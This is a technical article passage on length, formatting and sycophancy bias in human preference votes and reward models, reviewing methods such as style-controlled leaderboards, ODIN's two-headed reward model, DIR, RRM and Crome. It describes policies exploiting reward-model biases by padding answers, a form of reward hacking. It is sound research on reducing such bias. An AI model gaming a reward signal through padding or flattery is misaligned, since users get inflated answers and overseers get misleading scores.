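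LMSYS described its analysis as observational from the start and acknowledged that it did not account for a correlation between length and quality. It gave the example of a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem, which makes an answer both longer and better. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials. When Chen and colleagues added tone the following year, they also described their analysis as observational.

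In the invented comparison, A led by 0.41 before the adjustment subtracted 0.50, on the assumption that the whole length effect was bias. If a fifth of that effect came from useful content that B left out, the adjustment should subtract only 0.40, and A would stay just ahead. Ranking B first is therefore correct only if at least 81% of the length effect is bias, and the true share can't be determined from the votes.

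*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) makes the point more systematically for model judges by splitting the win rate into two components. Desirability, which does not depend on length, covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content. Information mass, which does depend on length, is the amount of information in the answer. In the paper's controlled experiments, length influenced the judges' preferences by changing the information mass. On this account, much of the apparent preference for longer answers is a preference for more information, which most developers would want to reward at least up to a point.

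The same paper proposes a method called AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer from the same length range. One advantage over regression is that the judge sees two answers of similar length, so there is no need to predict what it would have preferred. But matching doesn't determine how much length should count. Because each answer is compared only with one of similar length, a model gets little credit for giving a full explanation where one is useful, and little penalty for padding.

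Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested whether an adjusted ranking better reflects what models can do. They used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site for comparing models, to rate 116 models without adjustment, with an adjustment for formatting, and with a full adjustment for formatting, length and language, including variety of vocabulary. The full adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places.

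They then compared each ranking with benchmarks that don't rely on votes. The rank correlation with a broad capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which covered 38 of the models, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 with the formatting adjustment and 0.64 with the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment gave a lower correlation than the raw ranking on all seven benchmarks with enough models, and the full adjustment did so on six. The differences between the raw and formatting-adjusted rankings were all small enough to be due to chance. These results don't show that adjustment does harm, but they don't support the idea that removing the effect of style isolates capability.

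This does not contradict the gain from 0.94 to 0.98 for AlpacaEval, because Dubois and colleagues measured agreement with human voters, while Zilinskas and colleagues measured agreement with tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Most of those tests score a padded answer and a concise one equally if both are correct, so they can't be used to tell whether the adjustment penalizes padding.

Individual cases can make style control look better than it is. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th, a ranking many observers would find more believable. But it also moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th, below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12th, although Epoch AI's index puts the Pro model well ahead. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that an expectation about which model should win is not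 independent evidence.

Their data also suggest that a single coefficient for length is too crude. A one-standard-deviation lead in length went with 45% higher odds of winning among answers of below-median length, but only 6% higher odds among longer answers. This would happen if extra words first add missing content and later add little, although a pure taste for length could fade in the same way. Similarly, a lead in bold text went with 16% higher odds in conversations with one user message, but 3% higher odds in longer conversations. Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so this difference may come from the kinds of questions they ask rather than from closer reading in longer conversations.

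Coefficients also differ between sites. In Huang and colleagues' first round of voting, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17). In the second round, the coefficient for length was 0.39 and bold text had no effect. Some of this variation is noise, since each round had only about a thousand usable votes. Still, a developer who applied Arena's coefficients to a different group of users could easily correct by the wrong amount.

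Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This seems right, because the raw ranking predicts which model people will choose when they see the answers as written, and it can differ a lot from the adjusted ranking. In Huang and colleagues' second round, for example, an assistant trained by Nvidia's own staff and one trained by the AI agent GPT-6 Astra had almost equal ratings after style control. In direct comparisons, voters chose Nvidia's version 39 times and the other 18 times, although some of those comparisons involved web search and did not count towards the ratings. If two models change places when style control is on, the votes alone can't show which is better. Finding out would require an experiment that varies length or formatting and keeps the content fixed.

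### The votes stay the same

Regression adjustment corrects a ranking of models but does not change the preference labels. For example, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, reads a public file of votes, fits model strengths and style coefficients, and prints the ratings. It leaves the winners recorded in the file unchanged. A reward model trained on that file would still learn that long answers tend to win. In the invented comparison, A's answers would still be preferred in 60% of the labels, even though the leaderboard put B first.

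Dubois and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could adapt their method to RLHF, and later work has applied local regression to a reward model's scores. Without such a step, style control can affect training only indirectly, by giving developers less reason to lengthen answers to raise a model's rank.

Huang and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when training uses the unadjusted votes. Ten AI agents had each trained a chat model from the same starting point. After the first round of voting, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The researchers did not tell the agents that longer answers had an advantage. Five of the ten models then wrote longer answers. The largest increase was in the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. It rose from last place to second in the raw ranking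 and to fourth in the style-controlled one.

The model did more than learn to pad. A fifth of its earlier answers were shorter than 150 characters, and most of its improvement survived style control, which suggests that voters were right to find those answers too thin. By contrast, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with Nvidia's assistant after style control. Some of the changes in length came from the two rounds having different questions, and the agents could also use training data other than the votes.

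## Reward models with separate heads for quality and length

Leaderboards remove the effect of length after votes are collected. Designers can try to do something similar while training a reward model. They give the model one output that tracks length and another for everything else, fit the sum of the two to the preference labels, and discard the length output before training a policy. The labels don't change, but the part of them explained by length should no longer affect the policy.

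### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how large that part can be. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT has human labels on long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both the good replies and the deliberately bad ones.

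To separate reward gains due to length from other gains, they grouped answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the average reward rose within each band. They also ran PPO with the reward model replaced by a formula that rewarded an answer only for coming close to a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
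| Share of the reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, ordinary reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough figure, because few of the trained policy's answers were as short as the starting model's. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%.

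Models judged the comparisons, and their bias toward long answers can't fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to make them longer.

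Simple fixes helped only in part. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped PPO from making progress on two of the three datasets. The researchers also balanced the training data, removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. On Stack, this reduced the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy wrote much shorter answers and beat the ordinary one in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, only slightly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed (0.67 to 0.62), and the policy got worse.

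Balancing can fail because a reward model doesn't learn equally from every pair. Singhal and colleagues found that their models' confidence stayed low on most of the data and rose on a small set of easy pairs, mostly ones in which the longer answer had won. When a model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

### A second model to absorb length

Designers can reduce length bias in a reward model by training a separate component to capture length, then discarding it. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, did this with a product of experts, a technique that trains two models together by multiplying their outputs. They paired a main expert of 7 billion parameters with a "bias-only" expert meant to pick up length. Training pushes the main expert less toward patterns that the bias-only expert already explains. The researchers dropped the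 bias-only expert before PPO.

The loss has no term for length, so Shen and colleagues steered the bias-only expert towards length indirectly. They made the expert small (560 million parameters), gave it a higher learning rate, and added noise to its input that blurred the meaning of the words but left their number unchanged.

The correlation between reward and length fell modestly in all three reward models the researchers tested, from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15. In one test, the new policy's answers averaged 586 tokens, compared with 689 for the ordinary policy, and human raters preferred the new policy's answers 57% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The researchers acknowledge that the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

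It's also unclear what the bias-only expert learned. At every model size tested, it predicted the labels almost as accurately as the main expert (66.7% against 67.5% at the largest size). On Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, always choosing the longer answer was right only 56 to 63% of the time. The data were different, but the comparison suggests that the bias-only expert also learned a good deal about content, some of which may have been lost when that expert was dropped.

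### Two heads on a shared representation

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, told the model explicitly which part was length. An ordinary reward model has one head, the final layer that outputs the score. ODIN has two, which read the same internal representation of the answer. One outputs a quality score q and the other a length score l, and training minimizes:

loss = ranking term + λ_L · (length term for chosen answers + length term for rejected answers) + λ_O · orthogonality term

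- ranking term = −log sigmoid([q(chosen) + l(chosen)] − [q(rejected) + l(rejected)])
- length term = |corr(q, length)| − corr(l, length)
- orthogonality term = |w_q · w_l|

The ranking term is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores, so the heads are trained together to predict the raters' choices. The length term is computed over a whole batch of answers, since a correlation can't be computed from one. Its minimum is −1, reached when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. In the orthogonality term, w_q and w_l are the weights each head applies to the shared representation, and the term is zero when the two weight vectors are perpendicular. Setting w_q to zero would remove the quality score's correlation with length, but only by making the score constant. The designers prevent this by normalizing both sets of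 weights. They set λ_L and λ_O to 1.

Suppose a rater prefers a 120-token answer about boiling eggs to a 40-token one, and the sum of the quality and length scores is one point higher for the longer answer. The table shows two ways that point could be divided between the two heads, with invented values for the rest of the batch.

| | Length mixed into quality | Length separated |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer's lead on the quality head | 0.8 | 0.2 |
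| Longer answer's lead on the length head | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ranking term | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Correlation of quality score with length | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Correlation of length score with length | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Two length terms together | 0.30 | −1.84 |
| Orthogonality term | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total loss | 0.71 | −1.53 |

The ranking term is the same in both columns because it depends only on the sum. The other terms push the model towards the second column. Removing the length head then cuts the longer answer's lead from 1.0 to 0.2 and its predicted chance of winning from 73% to 55%.

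If the rater had chosen the short answer, the length head would still score the long one 0.8 higher. The quality head would then need to score the short answer 1.8 higher to reach the same ranking loss. Short answers that raters prefer therefore strongly influence what the quality head learns, much as they would in a regression that controls for length.

### ODIN's effect on the reward model

The designers trained ODIN on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. *ODIN* reports that, on held-out pairs, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.451 for an ordinary reward model to −0.03 for the quality head, while accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. The length terms alone reduced the correlation to −0.05 with no loss of accuracy.

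The quality head still favoured longer answers when it compared two answers to the same prompt. It agreed with the raters on 82.4% of pairs where they had chosen the longer answer and 45.4% of pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. The ordinary reward model agreed with them on 86.8% and 39.3%, respectively. Since the raters chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, the quality head must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73%, and the ordinary model in about 78%.

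ODIN calculates the correlation between score and length over answers to many different prompts, so it can be near zero even when the scores favor longer answers to each prompt. Suppose an easy prompt has answers of 50 and 100 tokens, with scores of 2.0 and 3.0, and a hard prompt has answers of 150 and 200 tokens, with scores of 1.5 and 2.5. The correlation over all four answers is zero, but the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher, so best-of-N would choose it both times. Singhal and colleagues' measure would have detected this preference because it compares answers to the same prompt.

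### The evidence from trained policies

The ODIN paper then trained policies from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, using PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The score was 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons, so a policy that won 60% of comparisons and lost 20% would score 90.

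Because GPT-4 also tends to score longer answers higher, the designers ran each method with many settings and compared the best score it reached at each average length. ODIN's policies scored higher than those trained on the ordinary reward model at every length from 210 tokens up (the starting model averaged 220). They also did slightly better on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, scoring 34.6% against 33.9% at 230 tokens and 34.6% against 33.7% at 260. Scores on three other benchmarks hardly differed.

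In a small human study, eight college students compared policies with responses of similar length, using 60 prompts per comparison. They preferred ODIN's policy in all five comparisons, by the widest margin at 260 tokens.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) consider this evidence incomplete. The main results score each policy against the starting model, so they don't directly compare ODIN's policy with an uncorrected one. The only head-to-head comparison, which includes the human study, is with policies trained with a length penalty, so it shows that ODIN beats another remedy but not how much it improves on no remedy. All the policies also started from the same model, and nobody checked whether they had picked up other faults in place of length bias.

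The first objection seems weaker. Scoring two policies against the same opponent at the same length is a reasonable indirect comparison, and some of the "ordinary" policies used length penalties and other tricks that made them harder to beat. The lack of independent confirmation is more worrying. Lamparth and colleagues describe two attempts to reproduce ODIN, and neither found an advantage. In the first, by Bu and colleagues (2025), ODIN's policy won 28% of comparisons under a model judge and an uncorrected policy won 31%. But ODIN's answers were about a fifth shorter (206 tokens against 261), so a near-tie could count as a mild success if the judge was biased toward longer answers, as model judges tend to be. In the second, by Kim and colleagues (2026), ODIN's length-controlled win rate was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for an uncorrected policy. The starting model scored 17.0%, also higher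 than ODIN, which suggests that something may have gone wrong in training.

### Guarantees, and the assumptions behind them

ODIN's length term measures only linear relationships. Two methods from late 2025 aim for full statistical independence, in which knowing the spurious feature would not help predict the score.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, treat a text as the product of hidden factors. Some of these depend on a spurious feature S, such as length, and the rest are independent of it. The researchers prove that a model can recover the independent factors, up to a reversible transformation, under two main assumptions:

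- The hidden factors determine the text, and the text determines the factors, so no information is lost in either direction.
- S has a rich enough influence. Any event that involves the S-dependent factors must change in probability between at least two values of S.

A reward model trained only on the recovered factors would then be unaffected by S. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly. In a simulation where the true factors were known, the method recovered them with an average R² of 0.83.

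A further theorem covers spurious features that nobody has identified. The method uses differences between raters to find the factors that influence all of them. Each rater's reward must be a linear function of some of the factors, and the factors and the raters' weights must vary enough to tell the factors apart. The shared factors are the legitimate ones only if every rater cares about all the legitimate factors and no spurious factor influences every rater. If every rater preferred longer responses, the last condition would fail, and the method would classify length as a legitimate factor.

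The method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses text into a few numbers and reconstructs it, with a penalty that keeps some of those numbers independent of S. A small reward model then takes only the independent numbers as input. In one experiment, the researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." so that it usually went with correct answers in training, then changed how often the two appeared together in the test. The method's worst-case accuracy was 63%, a clear improvement on an ordinary reward model's 47%, though that baseline was low, since random scores got 49%. The researchers didn't test length on real text or train any policies.

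### Hiding length from a classifier

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. It is zero only if the two are independent. Their method, DIR, maximizes

I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(predicted preference; bias label)

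where the bias label records whether the chosen answer is the longer one. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large model, so DIR uses estimates. The usual ranking loss stands in for the first. For the second, a small classifier looks at the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers and guesses which is longer. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier does no better on the pair's true label than on labels borrowed from other pairs.

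On RM-Bench, DIR lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods in the study. Length still accounts for about 22% of the variation in scores, down from 28%. The test may understate DIR's effect because it appears to pool answers to different prompts, whereas DIR's classifier predicts only which of two answers to the same prompt is longer.

The ordinary reward model's 0.533 is surprising because the chosen answers in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Li and colleagues conclude that the standard training objective produces a "longer is better" rule even when the data contains no such preference. But the averages don't show how often the longer answer was chosen, and the bias may have come from the language model they started with.

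The policy results are more encouraging. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the DIR policy won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline on Arena-Hard, and its answers were shorter, averaging 679 tokens to the baseline's 754. The table shows average accuracy after PPO with each remedy, over nine benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
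|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 62.8 | 55.7 |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| Product of experts | 63.1 | 57.9 |
| ALBM (two heads, length head kept) | 63.9 | 57.7 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 59.3 |

About three-quarters of DIR's gain over the first starting model comes from one trivia benchmark, on which that model scored unusually low. DIR's lead over ALBM is spread more evenly across the benchmarks. The study didn't include ODIN.

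### Why zero correlation is a doubtful target

Li and colleagues also tested DIR on formatting by adding training pairs in which the bold version of a text was preferred to the plain version. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89% of the time, and DIR reduced this to 51.2%. The correct rate here is known to be 50%, because the two versions have the same words.

Removing all correlation with length from a quality score can also remove real differences in quality, because some of the extra words in a longer answer may be useful. Suppose the true correlation between quality and length is 0.3, so that an answer one standard deviation longer than average is typically 0.3 standard deviations better. A score with no correlation to length has to ignore that difference. The best such score would still correlate with true quality at 0.95, so it would do very well on a benchmark. But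 it would consistently underrate long answers, and a policy trained on it would learn to leave out useful content.

Lamparth and colleagues report that, in Bu and colleagues' tests, length-balanced data and the two-head design both lowered the correlation with length but more than doubled the error rate on prompts for which raters preferred the longer answer. Ng and colleagues' method aims for full independence from length, a stricter version of the same target. If completeness correlates with length, their definition treats completeness as a factor to discard.

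Bu and colleagues designed ALBM in response. It keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt, so it can reward length in a step-by-step proof but not in an answer to a request for a date. In comparisons between a policy trained with ALBM and an uncorrected one, a model judge preferred the ALBM policy 37% of the time and the uncorrected policy 28% of the time. The ALBM policy's answers were also shorter (228 tokens against 261). These results come from a single training run. ALBM also learns the weights from the biased labels, so if raters like padding in proofs, it can learn to reward padding there.

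A developer could instead keep ODIN's design and replace |corr(q, length)| with |corr(q, length) − c|, where c is the correlation that quality should have with length. To choose c, the developer would need a separate set of answers graded for correctness and completeness by people told to ignore length, and those graders might also fail to ignore it.

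## Training on edited pairs that isolate one feature

Two-headed reward models change how the model uses existing training pairs. A developer can also add pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. If a padded answer and a concise one contain the same facts, any gap between their scores must come from the padding, and the pair's label determines how large that gap should be. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation because the edited answer represents what the original would have been with one feature changed.

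Similarly, a split-ballot survey can ask half of the sample a question with the word "forbid" and the other half the same question with "not allow". The survey only measures the effect of the wording, whereas training on edited pairs is meant to remove the effect of the feature. One word of a question is also much easier to change than one feature of a long answer.

### Labelling an edited pair

Suppose the added pair is the two egg answers, identical except that one opens with "Great question!" The developer can label the plain answer the winner or call the pair a tie. For a tie, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible winners:

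tie loss = −½[log sigmoid(g) + log sigmoid(−g)], where g is the friendly answer's lead in score

| Friendly answer's lead | Loss if the label is a tie | Loss if the plain answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

The tie loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so it trains the reward model to ignore the opening. The other loss keeps falling as the friendly answer's score drops further below the other answer's, which trains the model to penalize the opening.

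Ties work poorly against a feature that raters sincerely like. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 labels, the friendly answer won 53% of the time. Adding 10,000 ties, each counted as half a win for each answer, lowers that share to 51.5% and only halves the score gap, from 0.12 to 0.06.

Ties work much better when raters care about something that only tends to accompany the feature, such as completeness in the case of length. A tie between a padded answer and a concise one separates completeness from length, and the model can fit both the ties and the original labels by rewarding completeness alone. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) prove results only for this favourable case, because they assume that preferences depend entirely on legitimate features.

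### Five features tested one at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites and ignored the original. Both are GPT-4o rewrites, so the model's typical phrasing should not favour either one.

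Three people judged each pair. The researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and three model judges, and found 39.4% disagreement overall. The reward models disagreed with people over 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, which people liked nearly as much as the models did. The model judges stood out on sycophancy, choosing the more agreeable answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

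The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 33.7%. The human result is surprising because raters in ordinary datasets usually choose the longer answer. It is further evidence that much of what raters like about long answers is their content.

The researchers then searched 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data for the source of the biases. When only one answer was a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, whereas the panel preferred the jargon version in 20.9% of edited pairs. The training labels could therefore have caused the models' bias toward both features. They explain the length and vagueness biases less convincingly, because on those features they roughly matched the panel's preferences. Those biases may instead come from the language models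 that the reward models were built from. Retraining on balanced labels would have tested the link directly, but the researchers didn't do this.

### How much the added pairs helped

To reduce a bias, the researchers found training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these edited pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average RewardBench score hardly changed. The table gives changes in percentage points.

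| Feature | Change in how often models chose the edited answer | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) | Agreement among the human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | 85.7% |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | 77.3% |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | 71.9% |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | 74.1% |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | 80.7% |

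Results clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The vagueness result needs some caution because the researchers judged that feature themselves and knew what the vague answers were supposed to look like.

The results for length and sycophancy are weak evidence either way. Three people choosing at random between two answers would score about 75% on this measure of agreement, so the panel's verdicts on individual pairs were close to random. Even an ideal reward model would disagree with many of them. However, the panel's overall preference against padding is too large to be due to chance.

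Each training pair sets a better answer without the feature against a worse answer with it, so the pairs don't strictly isolate the feature, and the answer that has it is always the rejected one. If the chosen answer leads by one point on quality and the model is already indifferent to jargon, the loss is 0.31. Deducting a point for jargon would lower the loss to 0.13, so training continues past indifference and teaches the model to penalize jargon. This probably explains the lists and sycophancy rows. Before the fine-tuning, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and favored sycophancy less than people did, and the added pairs lowered both preferences.

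For sycophancy, that may be what a developer wants, because people's own verdicts tend to favour flattery.

The researchers also trained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. The models then chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, the jargon answer about 23%, down from 47.5%, and the vague answer 38.5%, down from about 61%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. One round of training can evidently reduce all three biases, although the models still chose longer answers more often than people did.

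### Borrowing answers from other questions

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, describes an earlier method that needs no editing and no list of biases. It pairs each question with the answers to two other questions picked at random, so each question has two answers of its own and four borrowed ones. The method counts either of the question's own answers as better than any borrowed answer, which gives eight new pairs, and counts any two borrowed answers as tied, which gives six more.

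Suppose a neatly formatted essay on tax won its original comparison. As a reply to the egg question, it loses to a plain "nine minutes" and ties with an unformatted paragraph about global warming, so its headings now appear on the losing side as often as on the winning side. In the original data, about 60% of the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones, but in the enlarged data the lengths were much more balanced.

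The robust reward model (RRM) scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on hard chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the researchers used each model to pick the best of 64 answers, the average length of the chosen answers fell from 2,992 characters with the ordinary model to 1,770 with the RRM. The length-controlled win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and even the raw win rate rose from 57.6% to 63.0%.

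They also trained policies with direct preference optimization, using each reward model to label the pairs. The length-controlled win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary model, 48.3% with ODIN and 52.5% with RRM. ODIN did better here than in the two failed reproductions in the previous section, but its lead designer co-authored this study, so the result isn't independent confirmation. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) gives RRM some outside support, reporting that borrowed answers also worked in its tests.

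The ties contributed little. Without them, the policy's length-controlled win rate fell from 52.5% to 51.7%, and its score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, rose slightly, from 8.31 to 8.44. Most of the benefit came from the pairs in which the preferred answer addresses the question and the rejected one was written for a different question.

### Crome's causal and neutral pairs

Borrowed answers are too obviously wrong to teach a reward model to notice subtle mistakes, so Srivastava, Singh and colleagues added edited answers in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). In their method, called Crome, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five qualities that matter for each question. It then rewrites the chosen answer to be worse on each quality in turn, and the rejected answer to be better on each. Each rewrite and its original form a causal pair, in which the version with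 more of the quality is labeled as preferred.

One question in their data asks for a table of two causes of global warming. The chosen answer explains that greenhouse gases trap heat. A version edited to be less accurate keeps the table but says that the gases make the sky brighter. The original is the preferred answer in this pair.

A neutral pair consists of two existing answers attached to an unrelated question and labeled a tie. For example, the two tables could become replies to "How long should I boil an egg?" Neither table helps answer that question, so the difference between trapping heat and brightening the sky no longer matters, nor do any changes in length or tone that came with the edit.

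The researchers discarded pairs that an ordinary reward model already handled well. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original 60,000 pairs. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy for models that read both answers together and models that score each separately.

| Starting model | How it judges | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Together | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
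| | Separately | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Together | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| | Separately | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Together | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| | Separately | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

Crome's lead over RRM was largest on safety, at 6 to 12 points. On hard chat questions, it did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons. Crome did well on reWordBench, which checks whether a reward model still picks the right answer after changes such as paraphrasing or stray punctuation. When Gemma-2-9B judged answers together, accuracy was 60.0% for the ordinary model, 64.7% for RRM and 72.7% for Crome.

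Part of the improvement seems to come from the editor's knowledge. When the researchers replaced Gemini with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, as the editor, Crome's lead over RRM fell by more than half, from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than transfer knowledge from a stronger model.

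In best-of-N tests, GPT-4 compared the answers picked by Crome with those picked by an ordinary reward model. Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% with 4 candidates, and won 45% and lost 22% with 32. The rest were ties. Crome won about two-thirds of the decisive comparisons at both sizes, so it didn't become more reliable with more candidates. Its lead probably grew because the two reward models picked the same or equally good answers less often.

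Crome's safety results are weaker when it chooses among candidate answers than on RewardBench. Harmful prompts led to harmful answers 32.2% of the time when Crome chose between 2 candidates and 39.4% when it chose among 32. The ordinary reward model did worse, at 32.8% and 42.1%, but Crome's rate would have fallen with more candidates if it reliably preferred safe answers.

### What neutral pairs leave out

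Neutral pairs only cover answers that don't fit the question. Srivastava and colleagues intend them to teach a model that overrates bullet points to reward them only when the content is relevant. A reward model could learn that and still score a relevant answer with bullet points above an equally good one without them.

They also tried ties between relevant answers. In one version, the editor rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one while keeping the rejected answer's style. In another, it paraphrased an answer. Adding any type of tie gave better results than training on causal pairs alone. Ties built from unrelated questions scored best on RewardBench, and ties with matched content scored best on reWordBench.

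Ties therefore mattered more for Crome than for RRM, possibly because RRM's other pairs already balance style between winners and losers. Crome's edits can introduce new style differences, which the ties then have to cancel.

### Choosing which ties to add

A tie has no effect if the reward model already scores the two answers equally. If the scores differ by g, the gradient of the tie's loss with respect to that gap has magnitude ½ tanh(g/2), which is 0.38 for a gap of two points but only 0.03 for a gap of 0.12. Moya and colleagues therefore kept only the ties with the largest gaps.

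The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, trained with direct preference optimization. In one task, the safer of two answers was always preferred, and it usually had more emojis in the training pairs but fewer in the test pairs. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. Accuracy was 68.4% with 500 ties chosen by gap, compared with 59.3% with 500 random ties. In a task about recommending hotels, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

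RRM and Crome use a cruder filter, which drops any added pair if an ordinary model's predicted probability is within 0.2 of the label. For ties, this removes every pair with a predicted win rate between 30% and 70%, which is equivalent to a score gap below 0.85. The filter would discard a tie between the two egg answers, even though best-of-N sampling can turn a gap of 0.12 into a strong tendency.

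Ties can also strengthen a bias when the tied answers differ in several features at once. Suppose a model adds 1 point for length and deducts 0.2 for an emoji, and one answer in a tie is both longer and has the emoji. That answer scores 0.8 higher, so training reduces the gap by lowering the weights on both features, which shrinks the length bonus but increases the emoji penalty. In their simulations, Moya and colleagues found that some ties increased the model's overall reliance on spurious features.

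### Edits that change more than one thing

All these results depend on the editing model changing only the intended feature, which may be impossible for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* prompts GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else. In the paper's example, the edit adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, a mention of cortisol and a lot of jargon to a sentence about the benefits of exercise. A rater who dislikes the result could be reacting to any of these.

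In the training pairs, GPT-4o edits only the rejected answer, so a reward model could learn that text in GPT-4o's style tends to be rejected. This can't explain the improvement on the test pairs, where rewriting twice gives both answers that style, but it could distort the scores of ordinary answers.

Crome has a similar problem. To make the global-warming table less clear, Gemini deleted the explanations of how each cause warms the planet, which also made the answer less complete. Crome uses a language model to check that only the intended quality has changed, but this edit passed the check.

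Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that style can change along with quality, and they designed the neutral pairs partly for that reason. Their theorem shows that the number of edited pairs needed grows only slowly with the number of spurious features, but it assumes that style never changes along with quality, so it doesn't cover the edits they actually made.

*DynaCF* (2026) changes surface features with fixed rules, such as simple substitutions, rather than free-form editing. It requires edits to mathematics and code to preserve elements such as numbers. Rules are more predictable than a language model, but it is hard to write a rule that makes an answer vaguer or more flattering.

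### Who decides what counts as quality

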